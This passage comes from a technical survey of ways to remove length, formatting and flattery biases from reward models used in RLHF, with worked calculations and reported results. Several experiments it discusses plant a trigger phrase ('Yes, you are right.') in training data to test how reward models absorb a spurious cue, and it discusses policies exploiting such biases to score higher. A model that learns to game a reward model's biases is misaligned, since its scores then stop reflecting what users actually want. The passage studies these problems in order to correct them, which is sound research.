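| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |

On AlpacaEval, the method left all four newer models favouring shorter answers, although AllenAI's had already favoured them slightly. On GSM8K, it left all five models favouring longer answers.

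For example, suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1.0 and 1.1, and answers of 400 and 500 words to another score 4.0 and 4.1. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.91 points per hundred words, mostly because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Within each prompt, the longer answer scores only 0.1 points higher. Subtracting 0.91 points per hundred words therefore leaves the longer answer 0.81 points below the shorter one.

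The score difference between the two prompts may not mean anything. Preference pairs only compare answers to the same prompt, so training on them doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. On GSM8K, the slope of score against length across questions is probably negative instead. If harder questions get longer answers and lower scores, removing the pooled trend raises the scores of longer answers.

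The reversal within prompts is clear, but the practical effects were small in most cases. Best-of-64 selection with the calibrated scores had length-controlled win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against selection with the original scores. On GSM8K, calibration lowered the accuracy of the selected answers from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI's model and changed it by less than a point with the others. Lamparth and colleagues didn't tune the calibration for each reward model, and in their comparison it did worse than the projection from *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with their paper.

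Estimating the trend separately within each prompt would avoid this particular mistake. It would still subtract thoroughness along with padding.

### Correcting towards the human rate

All of these methods need a target, such as a model that ignores length, always prefers the shorter answer, or favours longer answers about as often as people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) argue for the last. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the preferred answer.

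Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, more often than people did. A model unaffected by length would choose it about half the time, if the rewriting changed nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a good reward model should choose the longer version about as often as people do and match their choice on each pair.

Their correction adds training pairs in which an answer people had rejected, rewritten to exaggerate the feature, loses to the answer they had chosen. The feature always counts against an answer in these pairs, and nothing in them stops the model at the human rate. On average, the correction still cut the gap between the models' rates and people's from 20.5 to 10 points. Disagreement about individual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

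But the debiasing overcorrected for lists and flattery. The models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. Further training against these features raised disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so they didn't reveal the problem.

A reward model can also match the human preference rate while disagreeing with people on many individual pairs. Suppose people prefer the longer version in 35 of 100 pairs. A model that always picks the shorter version disagrees with them in 35 pairs, while a model that picks the longer version in 35 random pairs disagrees in about 46. The first model has less disagreement overall, even though it disagrees with people in every pair where they preferred the longer version. For flattery, the models' rate was close to the human one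 before the correction, but they disagreed with people in about two out of five pairs. For length, the correction substantially reduced the models' preference but lowered disagreement by only 3.4 points.

The human rate is therefore more useful as a warning that a correction has gone too far than as a target. A developer also needs to know which answers people wanted to be longer, which a single percentage doesn't show.

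### Whether the human rate is itself biased

People can be wrong about which answer is better. The judges in this study had to explain their choices, which should have discouraged skimming, but they were paid one dollar for a task expected to take three or four minutes. That may not be enough time to notice that a confident, detailed answer is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people are less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive text.

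People chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time. By Bharadwaj and colleagues' standard of matching human choices, a model that chose it less often would be overcorrected. If the aim is accurate and useful advice, though, many users would be better off with such a model. Matching human choices is a reasonable goal when the choice is a matter of taste, but less so when the preferred feature makes an answer misleading.

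The human rate also depends on how researchers measure it. In a sample of the reward models' training data, answers with lists won 65.5% of the comparisons in which only one answer had a list. People's preference for lists was considerably stronger in the rewritten pairs, where the formatting was easier to notice, while their preference for jargon was weaker there than in the training data.

Majority voting also changes how often the longer answer wins. If each person independently has a 35% chance of preferring the longer answer, a majority of three will prefer it only 28% of the time. A correction that matches the reward model to the majority's rate would make it favour long answers less often than individual people do. If the people who like detail are always the same ones, majority voting can hide their preference almost entirely.

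*One Bias After Another* has a better target for maths, because a wrong answer should never win just by being shorter. Open questions have no such rule, so the best available target is probably the choices of people who have time to read both answers carefully, recorded separately by type of question and group of users.

### Preserving the mix of preferences

Another approach keeps the features but prevents any one of them from dominating. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training in rounds. In each round, a policy writes new answers, a model labels which are better, and the policy trains on those labels. A feature that wins slightly more often in one round becomes more common in the next, so the policy can drift far from the mix of preferences in the original human data.

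The method first uses GPT-4o to infer why people preferred each chosen answer. GPT-4o selects one reason from each of five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each group has five options, such as conciseness, clarity and vividness for style. A classifier then learns to predict suitable reasons from the prompt alone.

The next step keeps each stylistic reason's share the same as in the original comparisons. Suppose conciseness was the main stylistic reason in 20% of those comparisons, but the classifier predicts it for only 5% of new prompts. The method adjusts the predictions until conciseness is back at 20%, while changing them as little as possible overall. It then turns the assigned reasons into written instructions for the policy, such as a request for a concise answer. The policy writes its answers given these instructions, and the labels also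 depend on them.

The method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a version of Mistral 7B, an open language model, by 7.66 points, 2.11 points more than training in rounds with an ordinary reward model. It also reduced the growth of length bias, although it has no length penalty. That makes sense if drift towards a dominant preference partly caused the longer answers.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues' method is safer for less common preferences than a rule that discards whatever looks suspicious. If one prompt in twenty calls for vivid writing, the method keeps that share instead of letting clarity replace it everywhere. But GPT-4o inferred the reasons for people's choices, and these may be wrong because the people who made the choices never confirmed them. The method also can't preserve a share for any preference outside the 25 options. Because it assigns reasons to prompts rather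 than people, it can keep the right proportion of concise answers and still give them to users who wanted detail. And if the original choices rewarded a bad habit labeled as a friendly tone, the method would preserve that habit too.

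## Compressed reward models, weak preferences and rare qualities

The corrections discussed so far start with a feature identified in advance, usually length. An information bottleneck instead penalizes all the information a reward model stores about an answer, so whether the model keeps a feature depends on whether that feature predicts enough choices to outweigh the penalty.

### How InfoRM compresses an answer

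*InfoRM* adds a narrow stage between a reward model's activations and its score:

1. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra output layer, reads the prompt and answer. For each of 128 numbers (the size that worked best), it produces a mean μ and a spread σ.
2. The model draws the code S at random. Each number in it is μ plus σ times random noise. Without the noise, a single number could hold unlimited detail in its decimal places.
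3. A small network called the decoder turns the code into a score.

Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where X is the input and Y is the label. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is what the code reveals about people's choices. The second is everything else it stores about the answers, and β is the price of storing it.

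Neither quantity can be computed exactly for text, so InfoRM maximises a lower bound on the objective, called a variational bound. It replaces the first term with the log-probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice. It replaces the second with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the code's distribution is from a standard bell curve. For each pair, training therefore maximises

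log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)].

The σ at the start of this formula is the logistic function. Each number in the code adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the KL term, where μ is the number's mean and σ is its spread. A number that always has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 adds nothing, but it gives the decoder only noise. Moving the mean to 1 and the spread to 0.5 for one answer adds 0.82. With β = 0.1, this reduces the total loss only if it lowers the ordinary loss on that pair by more than 0.08.

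### What the InfoRM experiments measured

In simulations, a larger reward model replaced human judges, so the researchers could check whether the policy really improved. When they trained the policy with an ordinary reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the larger model eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even after the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

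Random flips are a poor imitation of a minority preference, though, because people with unusual tastes choose consistently, while flipped labels are mistakes unrelated to the content of the answers. A model that ignored all dissenting labels in the simulation would therefore have been exactly right.

The researchers also trained reward models on human comparisons from Anthropic's conversations and had GPT-4 judge the resulting policies. On questions about helpfulness, the InfoRM policy beat the ordinary one 54.5% of the time and lost 12%. Against an ordinary policy trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it won 49% and lost 19.5%. InfoRM policies also wrote shorter answers on a dozen datasets. *InfoRM* presents this as evidence that the bottleneck removes length bias, and notes that detail is relevant to people's preferences while mere length is not. But we can't tell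 from average length whether the shorter answers kept the detail.

Miao and colleagues extended the tests to four language models in 2025. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks that differed from the training data. On RewardBench, it rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama 2 7B and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5 7B. On new pairs from the training collections, accuracy changed by anywhere from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4. The results on safety questions were less consistent. With Qwen2.5, the InfoRM policy lost to an ordinary policy with the drift penalty by 37.8% to 29.7% on Anthropic's harmlessness questions.

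Li and colleagues got weaker results when they used InfoRM as a baseline. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, a policy trained with InfoRM averaged 62.8% on nine benchmarks, the same as before training, while one trained with a popular open reward model averaged 63.3%.

The main InfoRM results are broken down by dataset and language model, but not by user group or rare quality. Overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal the loss of a group's preferences or of a rare quality. If a quality matters in 1% of pairs and decides 95% of those, losing it completely lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

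### Which preferences are worth storing

An idealised example shows which preferences a bottleneck is likely to remove first. Suppose a feature differs between the two answers in a share p of pairs, and the answer that has more of it then wins with probability a. A lossless code has to record whether the feature differs and, if so, which answer has more. This takes h(p) + p bits per pair, where h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event:

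h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The code then provides p(1 − h(a)) bits about the choice. A feature is worth storing if its gain per stored bit exceeds the threshold.

| Feature | p | a | Gain in bits | Cost in bits | Gain per stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference held by 10% of users | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0036 | 1.5 | 0.0024 |
| Common mild preference | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0145 | 1.5 | 0.0097 |
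| Length, if the longer answer wins 58% of pairs | 1 | 0.58 | 0.0185 | 1 | 0.0185 |
| Rare decisive quality | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0071 | 0.091 | 0.079 |

In the first row, the other 90% of users are indifferent and choose at random, so the feature wins 55% of the time overall. Halving its lead over chance, from 10 points to 5, cuts the information it provides to about a quarter. The rare quality takes little information to store because the code nearly always records that the answers don't differ. Similarly, if a number in InfoRM's code stays at its default for most answers, it takes no information to store for those answers.

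Compression therefore threatens weak preferences first, and a minority preference looks weak in data that pool everyone's choices. As compression gets stronger, the reward model loses the minority preference first, the common mild one second, and the rare decisive quality last. Any compression strong enough to remove the length bias has already removed the first two.

A very high penalty, such as the 0.2 per bit in the earlier example, removes rare qualities too. But that penalty also removes any feature that differs in half the pairs, unless responses with the feature win more than about 92% of those pairs.

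This is close to a worst case for weak preferences, because it assumes that the code stores each feature separately. An encoder could instead add up the contributions of all an answer's features and store only the total. A weak preference would then need no space of its own. In the simplest case, with linear effects and normally distributed features, compression makes the total less precise but leaves the relative weights of the features unchanged.

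InfoRM probably combines features to some extent, because it predicts human choices about as well as an ordinary reward model even though its best β, 0.1, is higher than every gain per bit in the table. Nobody seems to have tested whether its latent code retains weak preferences.

### When the code forgets the user

Reward models that compress information about users provide more direct evidence. Variational preference learning (VPL) turns a person's past choices into a code, with a similar penalty for stored information, and uses the code to score answers for that person. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the code can contain no information about the user, a failure called posterior collapse. *VISTA* (2026), which predicts people's values from a few survey answers, describes the resulting model as learning to predict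 the choices of the population as a whole. Users with unusual tastes then get the same ranking as everyone else.

This happens even though information about the user can be very useful. In the example above, a code that also recorded whether the person belonged to the 10% would provide 0.05 bits about each choice and take 1.97 bits to store. Its gain per stored bit would be about ten times that of the pooled preference, even if the model had to store the person's group again for every pair.

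The penalty may not be the main cause of the collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning* suggests two others: human feedback is noisy and hard to compress, and the model can predict many choices from the prompt and answer alone. The paper proposes pairing each user with an invented one whose choices are all reversed, and training the model to give the two users opposite codes. *VISTA* uses the same technique.

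### How rare qualities are lost

The idea that compression destroys rare things has a history in image recognition. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning, which removes many of a network's weights to make it smaller. Pruning hardly changed overall accuracy, but the damage was concentrated in certain classes and in unusual images. In later work on photographs of faces, they found that the damage fell disproportionately on underrepresented groups.

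Unlike an information bottleneck, pruning doesn't weigh what a feature reveals about the label against the space it takes to encode. The pruning studies are a good reason to distrust average accuracy, but they don't show that a bottleneck would cause the same losses. Rare qualities are more likely to disappear from reward models for other reasons.

One reason is a lack of examples. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, a quality that matters in one pair in a hundred appears about 200 times, and one that matters in one pair in ten thousand appears twice. The rarer quality would still provide 0.045 bits per stored bit if it decided 95% of those pairs, but two examples are rarely enough to learn it. Even learning the more common one would lower the average training loss by only 0.005. Ordinary reward models have the same problem. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a reward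 model that handle rare situations get little training signal, which makes their predictions inconsistent and overconfident. That argument is the motivation for a proposed training method, not a measurement of how often this happens.

*Position* (2026) tested three reward models for robots on videos of real failures, and all three kept raising their scores while the robot was failing. The paper attributes this to a lack of bad behaviour in the training data. One of the models, GVL, gets its standards from general pretraining, where safety-critical failures are underrepresented. Another was trained on artificial failures, made by altering successful attempts, and these don't capture how robots fail in practice.

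Labelling mistakes make the shortage worse. Recognising a rare quality may take expertise that most annotators lack. If a quarter of the labels on the relevant pairs are flipped, the rare quality in the table wins only 72.5% of the time, and its gain per stored bit falls from 0.079 to 0.017, slightly below the figure for length.

Another reason is that a label records which answer won, but not how much the difference between the answers mattered. Suppose one answer contains a warning that could save the user's life, and an answer in a different conversation opens with a pleasant greeting. The warning wins only 90% of the time against an otherwise identical answer because some annotators don't recognise the danger, and the greeting also wins 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives both features the same credit, ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points.

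Suppose a developer can train the policy either to add the greeting in 2% of conversations or to add the warning in 1%. The greeting raises the average score by 0.044 and the warning by 0.022, so the greeting looks better. But if each warning is worth a thousand times as much to users as each greeting, adding the warning does 500 times as much good. Neither collecting more comparisons of the same kind nor removing the bottleneck would fix this.

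Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of the problem. No algorithm that uses only comparisons between answers can reliably find the language model people would prefer overall, because comparisons don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another. In their example, the choice is between correcting a factual error in one answer and improving the style of another. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers, and found that training with these judgments beat training with comparisons alone on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Willingness to pay could distinguish the warning from the greeting, but only if the people judging the answers recognised the danger.

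### Penalties for unusual answers

A policy may not learn a rare quality even if the reward model has. Miao and colleagues add a penalty to InfoRM for answers whose codes are far from those of the starting model's answers. They measure this distance relative to how much the starting model's answers vary in each direction, so a change in something that rarely varies is penalized more.

Suppose one number in the code records whether an answer contains a certain warning, independently of everything else. An answer with the warning is one standard deviation from the average if half of the starting answers contain it, but about ten standard deviations away if only 1% do. The penalty would therefore discourage the policy from giving a rare warning more often, even if users needed it.

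The penalty seems to catch many bad answers. The answers GPT-4 flagged as overly cautious, off-topic or repetitive consistently had unusual codes, while the codes of normal answers stayed close to those of the starting model's answers. With Llama 2, adding the penalty to InfoRM led to 39.2% wins and 16.3% losses on harmlessness questions, and 28.2% wins and 24.2% losses on helpfulness. But these tests didn't separately measure answers that were unusual because they were better, and a rare but necessary warning could easily resemble excessive caution.

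### Telling the model which bias to remove

Li and colleagues also limit information, but only about a named bias. Their method, Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models (DIR), needs a bias label for every preference pair. For length, the label records whether the chosen answer is longer. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The reward model learns to predict people's choices while making the label as hard as possible for the classifier to predict. A weight λ sets the balance between these two objectives.

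On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest correlation among the methods compared, but the reduction was modest. The ordinary model had learned to favour length even though the chosen answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, but the test doesn't show how much.

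Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. Accuracy on RewardBench also fell significantly. Li and colleagues call λ = 10 an over-correction and note that simple heuristics are often enough for the easy pairs. The stronger penalty seems to have removed cues that were often right.

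They also tested a planted bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the training pairs. The answer with the phrase was the chosen one in 70% of those pairs. When they added the phrase to rejected answers in the test set, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%. DIR, which had labels for the phrase, scored 86.2%, and InfoRM still scored 84% without them.

That is a good result for the generic method, and better than the calculation above suggests. The planted phrase provides about 0.06 bits per stored bit, so an ideal bottleneck would keep it long after discarding the mild preferences. The noise in InfoRM's code may limit how much any single feature can affect the score, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

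DIR's labels don't indicate whether the longer answer was better. If thoroughness helps the classifier predict which answer is longer, training discourages the reward model from representing thoroughness.

### What the identifiability guarantee requires

Ng and colleagues' method goes further than either of these because they prove that, under certain assumptions, it recovers the bias-free factors behind an answer. The first version of the proof requires a surrogate, a measurable stand-in for the bias, such as length. Here they define the bias-free factors as the largest set of factors that is statistically independent of the surrogate.

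Thoroughness isn't independent of length, so it counts as spurious by definition. It also satisfies the main technical assumption, that the distribution of the spurious factors changes enough with the surrogate. All the assumptions hold, so the method removes thoroughness, as the theorem guarantees.

The second version is the comparison of labelers described earlier, which needs no surrogate. The table shows how its assumptions apply to length, with thoroughness as a bias-free factor and padding as a spurious one.

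| Assumption | When length breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of the factors, plus noise | Detail helps only up to a point, or only for some questions |
| Different expected rewards produce different distributions of observed rewards | Length causes no special problem |
| The factors vary independently enough across answers | Thorough answers always contain proportionally more padding |
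| Labelers weight the factors in enough different ways | Everyone gives padding the same fraction of the credit they give thoroughness |
| Every labeler relies on every bias-free factor | Some labelers don't care about detail |
| No spurious factor influences every labeler | Everyone uses length as a quick sign of quality |

A partly genuine feature breaks the fourth assumption most directly. If every labeler's reward is proportional to thoroughness plus half the padding, the two always appear in the same proportion, and no number of labelers will separate them. The method can tell them apart if labelers skim to different degrees, because the proportion then varies. Even then, it keeps thoroughness and drops padding only if everyone values thoroughness and at least one person isn't swayed by padding.

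Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate. On synthetic data, the recovered factors matched the true ones well, with an average R² of 0.83 (1 would be perfect). For text, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in one dataset and built another from positive shoe reviews that mentioned colour and negative ones that mentioned size. They then varied these links in the test data. The method's lowest accuracy was 63% on the first text dataset and 60% on the second, against 47% and 31% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers had created the misleading link in both datasets themselves, so removing the feature discarded nothing of value.

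## Distrust of features that are easy to learn

Developers can apply a simplicity prior in two opposite ways. They can prefer the simplest reward function that fits the preference pairs, such as the one with the smallest weights, which discards complications like an exception for one type of question or one group of users. Or they can distrust any feature that a weak model can learn and keep it out of the reward. That removes length, formatting and stock phrases, but also every valued quality that is equally easy to learn.

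Suppose people value two features. A simple one adds 2 to the log-odds that an answer wins, and a complex one adds 1. The probability that people prefer an answer with only the simple feature to one with only the complex feature is then σ(2 − 1), or 73%. If a small model absorbs the simple feature, the main reward model gives weight only to the complex one, and the predicted probability falls to σ(0 − 1), or 27%. A bias toward simple functions might drop the complex feature instead, which would give σ(2 − 0), or 88%.

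Distrusting the easy feature does more harm in this case because it reverses the ranking. A policy that started out equally likely to give either answer, trained with β = 0.1, would end up giving the answer people prefer about once in 22,000 times. The two answers tie if the small model absorbs half of the feature, and the ranking reverses if it absorbs any more. If people cared more about the complex feature, dropping it would reverse the ranking instead.

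### A small model that absorbs the easy signal

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, brought the distrust of easy features into reward modelling. They adapted a technique called a product of experts, which other researchers had already used against dataset biases in language tasks. It works in three steps:

1. A "main expert", built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a "bias-only expert", built on one with 560 million, each score an answer.
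2. Training multiplies the two outputs, which amounts to adding their logarithms, and fits the result to people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
3. Developers discard the bias-only expert and train the policy on the main expert's scores.

The method never measures length. It relies on the small expert learning simple patterns first, so that the loss would barely fall if the main expert learned them too. To encourage this, Shen and colleagues gave the small expert a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of the words but not the length of the answer. However, the loss depends only on the experts' combined score, which is the same whether the main expert gets all of a feature's credit, half of it or none. The data therefore don't determine how much the main expert keeps.

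On conversations from Anthropic, a policy trained on the main expert wrote answers 15% shorter than one trained on an ordinary reward model. It won 57% of human comparisons against the other policy, counting each tie as half a win, though the evaluation used a limited number of examples. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with one base model, BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with another, LLaMA.

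The bias-only expert had probably learned much more than length. In tests with BLOOMZ models of four sizes, its accuracy at predicting human choices was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. At the largest size, the two scored 66.7% and 67.5%. Always picking the longer answer would have been right only 58% of the time in the Anthropic conversations that Zhao and colleagues used. The experiments don't show which of the other features the bias-only expert learned were ones that people valued.

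Yet the main expert was slightly more accurate than an ordinary reward model, so the two experts had probably learned much the same things. Another result suggests this too. When Shen and colleagues trained a policy on the bias-only expert alone, both of their debiased reward models scored its answers higher than any other policy's on one of the two sets of test prompts. The method may have done little damage to valued features only because it barely separated the two experts.

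### What later methods use instead

Later methods mostly rely on something more specific than ease of learning. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, which needs a list of shortcuts, such as length, tone and sycophancy, and penalises any correlation between the score and each of them. This handles several biases at once, but it also penalises whatever people value in an answer's tone.

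*RewardExplainer* (2026) compiles its list of suspected biases automatically by generating explanations of a reward model's preferences. It then adds a suspected bias to answers people rejected and trains the reward model to score these altered answers below the preferred ones. This is close to the design that overcorrected for lists and flattery in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. In those tests, the design worked better when they trained against length, jargon and vagueness together. The models then chose the longer version of an answer in 45.2% of pairs instead of 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people.

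*DynaCF* checks whether a preference holds when an answer's surface features change. Before training, hand-written rules neutralise things like formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases in the preferred answer. The rules are meant to preserve its content. If this greatly changes the answer's lead over the rejected one, or reverses it, the pair counts for less in the next training step. A pair whose lead changes by 0.6 points without reversing gets a weight of 0.4. An easy pair keeps its full weight as long as the preference doesn't depend on these surface features. But the rules still define what counts as surface, so they may neutralise a tone that people value.

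*DynaCF* reports results on RM-Bench, which presents good and bad answers in several styles. In easy pairs, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted. In hard pairs, the worse answer has those features, and in normal pairs the styles match. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% and hardly changed it on easy pairs.

The timing of the check made a large difference. When *DynaCF* measured each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% of an uncorrected model. The paper attributes this to the untrained reward model not having formed the relevant preferences yet, so reliable pairs can look suspicious. The experiment doesn't directly test the distrust of features learned early, but it is a reason not to base permanent corrections on a model's early behaviour.

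A benchmark can also define what counts as bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change a reward model's losses on RM-Bench. They used these estimates to reweight the training data so that the model would do better on the benchmark's hard pairs and worse on its easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones. It also fell by 1.5 points on normal pairs, where style can't help, so the model relied less on style but didn't get better at judging content.

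The reweighting also hurt performance on some safety questions. Wang and colleagues could trace most of this damage to a small class of training pairs because each weight belongs to a particular pair. Developers who discard whatever a small model has learned have no per-pair weights to check.

Deleting suspicious pairs seems riskier. Li and colleagues found that filtering format-biased pairs out of a training set only partly removed the bias and substantially lowered performance on RewardBench.

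### Why removing a spurious feature affects groups unequally

When training favors simple functions, removing a feature can reduce accuracy even if the feature adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They studied linear models with more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

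In their small example, the true target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s is 1 and the target is 2.

| Model | Weights on z₁, z₂, z₃ | Weight on s | Sum of squares | Effective weights on z₁, z₂, z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without s | 2, 0, 0 | none | 4 | 2, 0, 0 |
| With s | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2, 2, −2 |

The model that can use s splits the credit between z₁ and s because this makes the sum of squares smaller. By doing so, it happens to get the weight on z₂ right and the weight on z₃ badly wrong. For people who differ only in z₂, by one unit, removing s raises the squared error from 0 to 4. For people who differ only in z₃, it lowers the error from 16 to 4. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two groups, but its own weights give this result.)

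In a reward model, s could be length, and z₂ could be a kind of useful detail that never varied in the training pairs. A model that rewards length also rewards this detail by accident, and removing length removes that reward. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data doesn't solve the problem. Even when the spurious feature is unrelated to the target, removing it can increase the error, depending on what the training data left out. Length balancing could have the same problem.

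They then tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled photos to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
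| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the earring feature hurt the groups in which earrings predicted the right answer and helped the others. The smallest group gained the most, so this kind of correction doesn't always harm minorities.

The other test used Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral token. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but for comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones. Accuracy on toxic comments also became more equal across the terms, with the largest gap falling from 70.1 points to 28.4.

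A preference for simple functions doesn't explain all of this loss. Some comments were toxic about one identity but wouldn't have been about another, so the identity terms were partly genuine features. Some labels were also biased, including one that marked "username is gay" as toxic, so accuracy measured against them can't fully separate the loss of meaning from the loss of prejudice.

### Self-training and later results

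Khani and Liang's remedy is self-training. A model that uses the spurious feature first labels many unlabelled examples. A second model, which can't use the feature, then learns from both the original labels and the new ones. In the linear example, the second model has weights of 2, 2 and −2 and reproduces the first model's predictions exactly, including its mistake about z₃. On CelebA, self-training did better than the theory implies, recovering most of the lost average accuracy while keeping nearly all of the smallest group's gain. It helped less with the toxic comments, partly because the terms carried real meaning.

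This remedy would be hard to apply to length, because a developer can blank out a word but can't show a reward model an answer without its length. The new labels would also come from the biased reward model.

These results are from 2020 and used simple models with only 500 or 1,000 labels. In a further experiment with handwritten digits, removing the spurious feature did less harm on average as the training data grew. A reward model has far more data and starts from a pretrained language model, so the size of the effect may be quite different. The finding that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another has a closer modern parallel. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy more confident as it became less accurate.

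Later theory also shows that a preference for simple functions can make models rely on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear models trained with a penalty on squared weights. This penalty favors spreading weight across correlated features, because one weight of 1 adds a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. With enough data and no penalty, the model on average learns nothing from the spurious feature. But the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data is always in a range where the model relies on that feature and where a stronger penalty would make it rely on the feature more. Developers who tune the penalty on ordinary test data will therefore end up with a model that relies partly on the spurious feature.

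Developers can apply the same preference to the data by training only on easy pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks preference pairs by how badly models trained on other pairs predict them. Training policies with DPO on the easiest half of a widely used dataset raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary DPO, which is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of whatever is easy. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

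But minority choices tend to look difficult by this measure, because a model trained on pooled data usually predicts the majority's choice. Gao and colleagues found that flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help. Flipping labelling mistakes or minority choices would have brought them into line with the majority, so most of these pairs were probably neither. Even so, a filter based on this measure would remove any consistent minority preference early on, and an automatic judge that favours majority preferences wouldn't reveal the loss.

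### Whether biases are simpler than values

Distrusting easy features makes sense only if biases are usually easier to learn than the things people value. There are clear exceptions, including biases that are hard to learn and valued features that are easy to learn.

| | Easy to learn | Hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Valued | Answering in the user's language, stating uncertainty | Correct reasoning |
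| Bias | Padding, heavy formatting | Agreeing with a user's mistake, favouring one model's writing style |

Formatting fits the assumption well. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) compared answers in Markdown with the same words in plain text. Among features in the first ten layers of the reward models, those that best distinguished the two formats were mostly in layers 1 to 3, where networks typically process surface patterns. Switching off ten of these features raised accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench by 7.3 points on average across six reward models. However, surface features that people value are probably represented in early layers too, so a developer can't tell from the location which ones to switch off.

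Answering in the user's language is about as easy to recognise as formatting, since a few common words usually identify the language. Suppose answers in the wrong language lose 95% of the time, a penalty of 2.9 points, and a small expert absorbs all of it. A policy would still usually answer in the right language, because its starting model does, unless the reward favoured another language for some other reason. Suppose English answers score 0.5 points higher for such a reason, and the starting model answers 1% of Spanish questions in English. With β = 0.1, training without the penalty would raise that share to about 60%, whereas training with it would reduce the share to practically zero. This is an idealised calculation, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in a real reward model.

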